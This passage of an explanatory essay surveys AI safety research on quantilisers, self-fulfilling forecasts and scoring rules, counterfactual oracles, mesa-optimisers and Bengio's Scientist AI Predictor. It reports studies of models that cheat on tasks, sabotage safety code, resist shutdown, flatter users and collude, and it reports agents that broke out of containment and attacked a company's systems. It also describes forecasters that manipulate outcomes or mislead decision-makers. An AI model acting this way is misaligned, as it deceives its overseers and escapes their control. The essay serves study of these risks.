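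MIRI acknowledged that a great deal depends on the base distribution. If ordinary plans already cause some harm one time in 100, the guarantee with q at 1 per cent offers no protection, because it limits the risk only to 100 times the ordinary rate, which is 100 per cent. Risk also accumulates with repeated use. If a quantiliser makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent.

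Carey noted that the guarantee limits the damage only if there is also an upper limit on the value that the criterion leaves out. Otherwise, large hidden benefits in some ordinary plans could offset large hidden harms in others, making the base distribution look acceptable on average. A quantiliser might then choose the harmful plans and miss the beneficial ones.

Carey also tested quantilisation on three simple games, each with a misleading score. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its score for leaning forward. A program that maximised the score leaned over and fell. The quantilisers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they did better than the maximiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation of people in the hopping game but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was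 the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained programs only approximated true quantilisers, which may explain some of the difference.

A rough quantiliser is easy to make from an existing language model, by generating 1,000 answers and picking one at random from the ten with the highest scores. The base distribution is then the model's usual output, so the guarantee is only as good as that output. Training a model to quantilise by itself is harder, and a commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls it an open problem.

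### Accident and misuse

Human inspection and quantilisation both rely on the user wanting to avoid harm. One reader of Wentworth's scenario argued that it was really about misuse, because the danger came from giving everybody a very dangerous technology. The scenario includes both an accident and misuse. The inventor's part is an accident, because he would not have published the design if he had known what it made possible. Somebody who later builds the bomb, knowing what it does and wanting that result, is misusing the design.

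Accident and misuse call for different precautions. A more complete criterion and a clearer display would have helped the inventor, but they might help the bomb-maker just as much. To prevent misuse, people have to control who can use the system, what it will answer, and access to the materials needed to act on its answers. The same reader suggested keeping dangerous models' weights private and strictly limiting what released models can do.

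In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with a model they used to design medicines. The model normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. To warn about misuse, the researchers made it reward predicted toxicity instead, and within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. They did not make any of them, and a prediction is far from a usable weapon. But changing the scoring was enough to turn a program for finding medicines into one for finding poisons, even though the model had no goals before or after the change.

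In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported a weakness in one of the outside checks, the software DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. Protein-design programs could alter the sequences of known toxins so that some of this software failed to recognise them. The test was done on computers, and updates to the software then caught most of the altered versions. Screening examines the order, so it can work the same way whether the design came from a tool, an agent or a person.

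## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can start to change things as soon as people read it, whereas the drug and the power plant in the previous section could do harm only after somebody made them. If a website predicts heavy traffic on one road, drivers take another, and if a central bank predicts high inflation, shoppers may buy early and push prices up. So a system that only predicts and has no goals still affects the world whenever people use its answers. Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020.

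### Self-consistent answers

Let p be the chance of some event that a forecaster announces, and let f(p) be the chance that the event really has once people have heard p. The announcement is *self-consistent* if it is still right after everybody has reacted to it:

`f(p) = p`

If nobody reads the forecast, f(p) is the same for every p and there is exactly one right answer. If people react to the forecast, there may be one right answer, several or none.

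*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which every forecast proves wrong. A government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50 per cent, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 50 per cent proves wrong because the government acts on it, and a forecast of 50 per cent or less proves wrong because the government does nothing.

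This happens because the government's response jumps at 50 per cent. If f has no jumps, a self-consistent answer always exists. The graph of f(p) against p runs from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where f(p) equals p. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this result to economists in 1954, who were answering claims that nobody could correctly predict social events in public.

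Having several right answers causes a different problem. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will fail this year. If the published chance of failure is below one half, depositors leave their money in the bank, and the true chance is 0.05. If the published chance is one half or more, they rush to withdraw, and the true chance is 0.99. Both 0.05 and 0.99 are self-consistent forecasts. The forecast of 0.99 is also a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that comes true because it was announced.

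Developers often score forecasts by log loss, a penalty that grows as the forecaster gives less probability to what actually happens:

`loss = −ln(probability given to what happened)`

| Announced chance of failure | True chance after the announcement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are equally honest, but 0.05 has more than three times the expected loss, because a bank that will probably survive is harder to predict than one that is almost certain to fail. Even a forecast of 0.90, which is wrong by nine points, has a lower expected loss than the honest 0.05. So any process that selects forecasts purely for accuracy will favour the one that ruins the bank. It would favour the bank's survival just as readily if survival were more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson,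 2024) gives the worst case, where a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

The forecast with the best score need not even be self-consistent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank whose depositors react more gradually:

`f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)`

The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a run on the bank and 0 if there is not. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 then has an expected penalty of 0.09. If the forecaster announces that a run is certain, the true chance becomes 0.946 and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. The best-scoring forecast therefore exaggerates the chance of a run and also makes one more likely.

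Log loss and squared error are *proper scoring rules*, under which forecasters who cannot affect the outcome do best by reporting what they believe. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts do affect the outcome, every strictly proper rule sometimes gives the best score to a forecast that is not self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations, which used simple random reactions, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

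### Which training methods favour the easier outcome

Training a model only on historical data does not reward it for influencing the events it predicts, because those events were over before it made its forecasts. If a model learns from the results of forecasts that people have read, whether it is rewarded for influencing events depends on the training method.

Suppose the model announces 0.30 and the bank survives. One kind of training takes the survival as given, finds which forecast would have scored better, and moves the model slightly towards it. After many such cases the forecasts settle at about 0.05, but if they had started at 0.70, they would have settled at about 0.99. This method never compares the score for a surviving bank with the score for a failed one, so it does not select for failure. Ordinary gradient descent on observed outcomes and repeated retraining on the latest data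 both work this way. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions both methods lead to self-consistent forecasts, and that which forecasts they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point. That is better than selecting for failure, but a bank whose forecasts happened to start high would still fail.

In another kind of training, which includes many reinforcement-learning methods, the model tries different announcements and those that led to good scores are reinforced. Once the model has tried both high and low forecasts for the bank, it learns to announce 0.99. Developers can also introduce the same pressure without noticing. They might train every model by the safer method but choose between training settings by total accuracy on live forecasts. They would then tend to keep the settings that produced models whose forecasts influence outcomes.

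Hudson lists other ways the pressure could arise. A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score. Competition between companies could have a similar effect, for example if newspapers dropped any forecasting service whose record fell behind. A model trained only on historical data might also behave differently once it was deployed and could detect that its forecasts affected the results. Consequence-invariant training aims to remove the pressure from training by ensuring that the real-world effects of a system's answers never influence which system developers end up with.

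### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody sees. It works like this:

1. People ask for a quantity that they can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months' time.
2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. With some small probability, an erasure occurs. In that case no person ever reads the answer. An automated system keeps a private copy, waits for the true result and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.
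4. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

The reward rule is:

`R = I_E × S(F, o)`

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The oracle is rewarded only when nobody has read its answer, so it does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. The chance of erasure can be small, because it affects how often the oracle is rewarded but not which answer earns the most reward.

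If the bank's depositors would stay calm when they heard no forecast, the oracle would answer 0.05. It would gain nothing by announcing 0.99 and causing a run, because depositors see the forecast only when the oracle can't earn a reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke meant the design to work even for a hostile superintelligence. They assumed that the oracle is an agent of unlimited ability and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to give that answer, because it can no longer receive any reward by the time anyone reads it. They also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of permitted answers.

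The argument assumes that the oracle optimises only for this reward, and only until the episode ends. The oracle must also be unable to tamper with the automated scorer or affect whether an erasure occurs. After an erasure, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle predicted that they would, its answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, and the influence the design was meant to remove would return.

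The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in 100 is erased, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scored answers. When an answer is erased, people have to manage without the forecast, and they may also have to work to find out what the right answer was. If the question was whether a treatment will work, somebody still has to test the treatment so that the oracle's answer can be scored.

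The answers can also be wrong about what will happen, as Armstrong and O'Rourke showed in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people did see them, each company made 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the profit the oracle had predicted. For a company that would have made 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, and the company made 7.8 after people saw the forecast. This oracle would never give the self-consistent forecast for that company, 10.5, which would have come true after people saw it. The network's error fell to zero for the forecasts nobody saw, but not for the ones people read.

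### A set of answers in place of one

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, even though the person asking knows they will read it. If the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in.

How much this matters depends on the question. A government deciding whether to order social distancing wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, and a forecast of what would happen if it heard no forecast is close to that. But an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn gets a forecast of 6 when the true figure will be 7.8.

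Heitzig would rather ask what will happen once people have read the answer, and deal with the fact that several answers may be self-consistent. He imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct once announced, but 0.8 is unstable. Under the formula he uses in this example, announcing 0.75 would produce a true chance of about 0.74, and repeated forecasts would keep drifting down.

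If an oracle picks one of these numbers, it makes a decision about the founder's future that her question gave it no basis for making. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to choose numbers that lead to outcomes it happened to prefer, such as ones that are easier to predict. He therefore proposes that it report a set of probabilities determined entirely by a rule fixed in advance.

His rule has to define a self-consistent set. Requiring only that the true chance lies somewhere in the set after the announcement is too weak, because the set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always passes that test and gives the founder no information. There is also no single smallest set that passes, since the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both do. Choosing between them would bring back the decision he wants to avoid.

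He therefore adds a condition about how people use the answer. A reader who hears a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it. A set C is self-consistent in his stronger sense if it contains exactly the chances that can result when readers act on some part of it:

`C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C }`

Here f(C′) is the true chance if people respond to C′. The parts include the whole set and also the empty set, which stands for hearing no answer at all. The oracle can build the smallest such set in stages:

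1. If the founder hears nothing, her chance of success is 0.40. The set so far is {0.40}.
2. If she hears 0.40, she and her investors are discouraged and the chance drops to 0.31. The set becomes {0.31, 0.40}.
3. She might now respond to 0.31 alone, which gives a chance of about 0.23, or to both numbers together, which gives about 0.27. The set becomes {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40}.
4. The oracle continues like this, adding the reaction to every new part of the set, until the set stops growing.

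Each stage keeps all the earlier numbers, because every part of the old set is still part of the new one. The procedure also adds only numbers that every self-consistent set must include. Such a set must include 0.40, the reaction to silence, so it must also include the reaction to 0.40, and so on through every number the procedure adds.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that this smallest set exists. It applies to any rule that turns sets into sets and whose result never loses members when the starting set is enlarged. Such a rule leaves at least one set unchanged, and one of the unchanged sets lies inside all the others. Collecting the reactions to every part of a set is such a rule. Reaching the smallest set exactly can take infinitely many stages, but Heitzig shows that an oracle can get arbitrarily close in finitely many stages if it rounds its answers outwards.

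For the founder, the smallest set contains every number from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered numbers between there and 0.40. It excludes the more hopeful answers, 0.8 and 0.9, because the procedure starts from 0.40, below the tipping point at 0.8, and moves down towards 0.1. If readers' reactions did not affect the outcome, the set would contain only the ordinary forecast.

With this method, the oracle no longer chooses which prediction to report, but its report still influences the outcome. A founder who hears "0.10 to 0.26" may give up on a company that would have had a 90 per cent chance if she had heard 0.9. Heitzig accepts this, since people consult oracles to be influenced by what they learn. He also offers a more even-handed rule, which reports the smallest self-consistent set that includes the reaction to silence and every self-consistent number. Here it gives the whole range from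 0.10 to 0.90. That range omits nothing but is not much help, and the founder who hears it ends up with a chance of about 0.41, almost the same as if she had never asked. Somebody has to choose between the two rules in advance, and that choice could determine whether her company survives.

Both rules need an estimate of how people would react to each possible announcement, including those the oracle never makes. Only the estimate for the actual announcement can be checked against a result, and Heitzig lists this problem among his open questions. He suggests that a neural network could estimate the reactions while separate code built the set. The network would then be graded only on its accuracy and would get no training signal from the code's choice of set.

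He compares his rule with a proposal by Bengio and colleagues. They would also have code outside the predictor choose between self-consistent answers, using criteria that people write down and audit. One criterion they suggest is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which would select 0.05 for the bank. But people would first have to define harm, and the system's answers would depend on how well they did it.

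### Changing the score

Another approach is to keep asking for a single forecast and look for a scoring rule that does not reward influence. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistency, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the world reacts to the forecast. These rules must penalise errors at some probabilities vastly more than errors at others, which the researchers compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. The rules also still score some self-consistent forecasts higher than others, so the forecast that leads to the bank's failure could score best. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

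Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. For yes-or-no questions, Chan constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

Boeken and colleagues instead remove the part of the score that rewards predictability. The expected squared error of a forecast has two parts:

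`expected squared error = (p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))`

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The second measures how uncertain the outcome itself is. For the bank, the first part is zero at both 0.05 and 0.99, while the second is 0.0475 at 0.05 and 0.0099 at 0.99. So the whole advantage of ruining the bank comes from the second part, and a forecaster scored on the first part alone would have no reason to prefer either answer.

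Nobody can observe the true chance directly, but the first part can be estimated without bias from two or more outcomes that followed the same forecast. That could work for a forecast about many similar patients, but it is much harder for a particular bank, which can fail only once. Even where the estimate works, this score only makes the forecaster indifferent between survival and ruin.

Asking for *conditional forecasts* avoids some of these difficulties. In the outbreak example, the forecaster could say that there will be many cases if the government does nothing and few if it orders distancing. Both statements are right whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take in response.

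Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new reason to lie. In an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which both Boeken and colleagues and Hudson use, a decision-maker has two options and takes the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better option and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better option has a 0.2 chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, and the expected error drops to 0.19 because that outcome is more predictable. Nobody catches the lie, because nobody tries the better option. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules have this weakness in general. One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. But that requires a full statement of what the decision-maker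 values, and it gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which people who want a predictor without goals are trying to avoid.

Hudson solves the problem by making two or more predictors compete on the same conditional question. Each predictor's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable option, because the others benefit just as much. For each option, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast. If one predictor gives the better option a 0.2 chance of success and a rival correctly gives it 0.5, the decision-maker takes that option and the rival scores higher. If a predictor exaggerates the worse option's chance, the decision-maker takes that option, and the predictor scores lower than any rival that gave the true figure. Hudson proved that when all the predictors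 know the true probabilities, they have no incentive to mislead the decision-maker about which option is best.

Hudson tested this in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, and deliberately let the models learn from the effect of their forecasts on the decision. Without competition, the models became less accurate about the actions as a whole and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early, whereas accuracy and results both kept improving with competition. Competitive training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

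The theory assumes all the predictors have the same information, which is easier to arrange for copies of one model than for rival companies. It also assumes they aim only to maximise their scores. If two copies of a model shared some further goal, they could give the same false forecast, and each would still score zero, as they would if both had given honest forecasts.

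## Whether training produces goals nobody specified

Nobody would deliberately give competing predictors a shared goal of this kind, but training could still produce a goal in a system whose makers intended it to have none.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *implicit agency* for behaviour directed at a goal that the designers did not specify and may not be able to see in the system's answers. It could arise in at least three ways. The trained model might run a search of its own, it might copy the goals of the people whose writing it learned from, or its developers might reward it for the effects of its outputs.

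### A search inside the model

The idea that training could produce an optimiser inside a model comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Evan Hubinger and four colleagues published in 2019. Training is itself a search through possible models, using a criterion that developers choose. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the winning model might also search, using a criterion of its own. They called such a model a *mesa-optimiser*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

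1. Some tasks vary too much for a model to memorise a response to every situation. A compact, general search can handle new situations, so training may favour a model that contains one.
2. Training scores only what the model does. If two internal criteria lead to the same behaviour on the training examples, training cannot tell them apart.
3. The model's criterion may therefore differ from the developers', and nobody will notice until the two call for different behaviour.

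Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a model that understood it was being trained and had a goal that extended beyond training. Such a model would have a reason to behave as its developers wanted for the time being, so they could learn little about its goal from its good behaviour.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. During training, going right had earned just as much reward as going to the coin. This doesn't show that the program contained a search, because a simple habit of running right would explain what it did.

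In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found better evidence of an internal search in a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Nobody had programmed the network to plan ahead. The researchers could read from its internal activity where it was going to push the boxes later in the game, and they could watch these plans form. When they altered a plan inside the network, its moves changed to match.

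This is strong evidence that training can produce an internal search, at least in a small network that plays one puzzle. It is not evidence of an unspecified goal, because training rewarded the network for solving the puzzle and its plans were only about the boxes. A pure predictor could contain a similar search. Working out which moves are good helps to predict a grandmaster's next move, so a model that learns to predict chess games may develop a small chess engine inside it. We don't yet know whether a much larger predictor would develop a search aimed at the world outside its own calculations.

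### Copying people who have goals

A model that learns to continue human writing has to reproduce what people write when they want something. In September 2026, Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the patterns a model learns from such text include the writers' goals. He noted that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in it. If an employee in a story learns that he is about to lose his job, a likely continuation is that he tries to keep it. The model may continue in the same way when the story is about the model itself.

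Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in 2025 that gives this idea some support. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The model was trained only to imitate these examples and was not rewarded for the effects of its answers. Afterwards it gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of selected unrelated questions, including some recommending that AI enslave people. The researchers trained another model on examples in which users had asked for insecure code for a security class, and it gave almost no harmful or hostile answers.

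The comparison makes this strong evidence that imitation can spread a disposition well beyond the training examples, but weaker evidence that the model has a goal. The model may have learned to write like the sort of character who would give people dangerous code, and it can write that character's talk of ruling the world without doing anything to bring that about.

*AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could also explain *peer preservation*, in which an AI system breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems. This behaviour is hard to explain as a means to an assigned goal, because it does not help with the user's task and puts the system at risk. But people take risks to protect their colleagues and write about it, and models trained on that writing may imitate the behaviour. To test this possible explanation, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without such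 writing.

### Rewarding a model for the effects of its outputs

Most developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and training strengthens the ones that score well. The score may depend on whether an answer is correct, whether an action completed a task, or whether a person liked the reply. When it depends on a person's approval, the reply's effect on the reader becomes part of the criterion. Yudkowsky had warned Karnofsky that a tool's designers would end up including this effect in the criterion.

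Flattery is the best-documented unintended result of training. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Earlier research had found that people sometimes rate a flattering answer above a correct one, so training on people's ratings is the likely cause. However, a model could flatter people out of learned habit, without choosing its words for their effect.

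A 2025 experiment at the AI company Anthropic tested whether rewarding one kind of misbehaviour leads to others. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. It tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that reward taught the model to cheat, and that imitating what it had read about people who cheat probably shaped how it behaved elsewhere.

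Other experiments have found behaviour that looks like self-preservation. In a 2026 paper, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, even when told to allow it. By Omohundro's argument, a system whose goal is to finish the task would do this. But the results varied widely with the wording of the instructions, which suggests that whatever drove the behaviour was less stable than the chess robot's fixed goal.

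The most serious evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his September post, Bengio writes that agents in recent incidents broke out of containment to cheat on their tasks, and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. He hypothesises that a system trained by trial and error goes on behaving as if rewards were still coming, and that staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any rewarded goal. His explanation fits the July incident well, but nobody can rerun the incident without the reward training to see whether the agents would still have attacked.

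All the language models in these cases had learned from human writing, most had also gone through reinforcement learning, and many had a task to complete. The evidence is therefore good reason to expect unwanted behaviour from systems trained like this, but it provides much less information about a predictor that never receives a reward for the effects of its answers and does not learn by imitation.

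### The Scientist AI Predictor

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to develop such a predictor. The central component of the proposal, called Scientist AI, is the Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that building honesty into AI requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data.

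Bengio and colleagues would first change the data by converting every source into true statements, a step they call *contextualisation*. If the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data would record that the Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. The researchers would enter only measurements, results of computations and proven statements as plain facts. Whenever the data record that somebody claimed x, the system must include "x is true" among its possible explanations for the claim.

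Suppose a company claims that its new drug works. The Predictor initially gives the drug a 20 per cent chance of working. It estimates that the company would make the claim 90 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 60 per cent of the time if it did not, because the company wants to sell it either way. The claim raises the probability only to 27 per cent. Then an independent trial gives a positive result. If such trials give positive results for 80 per cent of drugs that work and 10 per cent of those that do not, the probability rises to 75 per cent.

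An ordinary language model asked to continue the company's announcement would probably write more praise for the drug. The Predictor instead uses the company's wish to sell the drug to help explain the announcement. This requires modelling the wish, but adopting it would not improve the Predictor's predictions.

The result of this kind of updating is called a Bayesian posterior:

`P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)`

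Here P_0 is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. It is meant to be neutral, for example by favouring shorter explanations. D_n is the dataset of n records, y is the statement being assessed and x is any further condition. Calculating the posterior exactly would take far too much computing power, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate it. The training penalty, J, is zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question.

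A second network, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help with a hard question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor also assigns a probability to each of these, so people have some reasoning to inspect.

The next requirement is consequence-invariant training. Developers fix the dataset before training starts. They may not reward, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual or expected results of people using its answers. They may record later events in a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as evidence to explain. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours it for producing one effect over another.

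Bengio and colleagues also define this property mathematically, by requiring training to treat alike any futures that the prior does not distinguish. In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the odds. Within a certain range, any forecast comes true. A predictor aiming for 10 would forecast a rise when the number was below 10 and a fall when it was above. A predictor that treats up and down as mirror images cannot do this, because any pull towards 10 would have to come with an equal pull towards −10. It could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so this symmetry does not rule out all steering.

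The Predictor takes no actions. Separate code, called the scaffold, selects its questions and controls how its answers are used, following written criteria that people can audit. These criteria also determine which forecast to publish when several would be self-consistent. The scaffold may search the web or run a program to improve an answer, but the results must not train the Predictor to steer events.

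Before the scaffold releases an answer, a *guardrail* asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the chance of some specified harm:

`increase = logit Q(harm | release) − logit Q(harm | withhold)`

`logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )`

The logit, or log-odds, is another way of writing a probability. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, the logit would rise by 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. The guardrail could check another system's actions in the same way, such as an AI agent's proposal to install a software patch. The combined system would then be an agent, even if the Predictor inside it had no goals.

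### The safety theorem

The posterior has no goals, but training produces only an approximation to it. Some approximations might underestimate risk in just the way that lets a serious harm past the guardrail. This could happen by chance, or because a search inside the network was aiming at the harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

1. The designers specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit on how far the system may raise its log-odds.
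2. A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of this harm by more than the limit, compared with a system that never answers. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison.
3. Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, so that those in the same band have about the same training penalty.
4. Before training, a network's weights are random. Among the random Predictors in each band, some share is dangerous. The largest share in any band is called `R_shell`.
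5. Training may raise the dangerous share within a band. `C_bad` is a limit on the factor by which it does so, in any band and at any point in training.
6. The dangerous share in every band is therefore at most `C_bad × R_shell`. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it cannot be higher.

`probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell`

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say this is simple algebra once a suitable `C_bad` exists. Whether this bound offers any protection depends on how small the two numbers are.

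They argue that `R_shell` is small because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. They suppose that this would take gradual influence over a long period, with 100 critical replies to each user. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

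They expect `C_bad` to be small because training uses no information about which Predictors would cause harm. Training could favour the dangerous ones only if they happened to share a feature that it favours for another reason. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argued that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

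### How rare dangerous Predictors are

The chatbot figure depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose one Predictor in a thousand has a blind spot for harm that builds up gradually, and so misjudges each critical reply with a probability of 99.99 per cent. It then has a 37 per cent chance of misjudging all 10,000. About one Predictor in 2,700 would therefore let the harm happen, because the same blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors.

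Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and say the theorem does not assume independence. They also accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affected the training penalty. They answer in part that training must include many questions about safety, so a broad blind spot would raise the penalty and move the Predictor into a different band. This helps if training later moves the Predictor out of that higher-penalty band. But `R_shell` is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, so the bound depends on the worst band.

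An untrained Predictor can also produce failures that look coordinated. A newly initialised Predictor may give nearly the same probability to everything, so its predictions would be almost the same whether a reply was released or withheld. Since the guardrail acts only on a difference, it would let nearly every reply through. If the chatbot behind it was harmful, users would come to harm without any coordinated pattern having developed inside the Predictor. The formal theorem covers a simpler case, in which the system releases only the Predictor's own answers, and an untrained Predictor's answers are probably too uninformative to do much damage. The theorem therefore fits a question-answering oracle better than the chatbot guardrail used to illustrate it.

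Researchers also cannot measure `R_shell` where it matters most, in the low-penalty bands that contain useful Predictors. Random networks predict so poorly that practically none would fall into these bands, so generating and testing them would not show what share of the bands is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics and having people search narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though a search that found none would not confirm it.

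The internal search that Hubinger worries about could affect both numbers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors makes no difference, because even a hidden optimiser would need a coordinated pattern of errors to do harm, and such patterns are rare within a band. But a goal is a shared cause that could coordinate thousands of errors. If an internal search also made a Predictor more accurate, training would tend to favour networks that contained one. The reply therefore works only if few of those searches have harmful goals, which the theorem does not establish.

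*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the proposal would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as AI agents, and that the method falls short in both practice and theory. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as claimed, and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

### What the theorem leaves out

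The theorem covers one danger, a Predictor that steers events towards harm. It does not cover people misusing an honest Predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. So it would not cover the power plant in Wentworth's scenario, unless the designers had named home-made bombs as a harm and the guardrail detected the connection. Bengio and colleagues also set aside the safety of agents built on the Predictor and of interactions between several Predictors.

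Safety here is also judged against the posterior, not the truth. If nothing in the dataset suggests that a chemical is toxic, the posterior may assign a low probability to harm from it, and a Predictor that gives a similarly low probability will count as safe. The theorem also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to push the posterior towards a harmful result.

Even with a perfect Predictor, small risks can add up. Suppose 100 answers pass the guardrail, and each raises the log-odds of some harm by 0.05. If these increases accumulate, they raise the log-odds by 5, which takes a 1 per cent chance of harm to about 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must separately check or assume that the whole series of approved answers stays within the limit. If it does, readers who doubt the claims about rarity can use a simpler argument, that with enough computing power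 the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe to use as the posterior would be. That argument does not rule out a dangerous Predictor appearing before training has got close enough to the posterior.

Another objection is that a network may contain information that its answers do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to state its reasoning in sentences, and that the Predictor's probabilities for those sentences have to be consistent with one another. A misleading explanation would usually make the probabilities inconsistent and increase the training penalty. They acknowledge that this reply covers only information the network can express in words.

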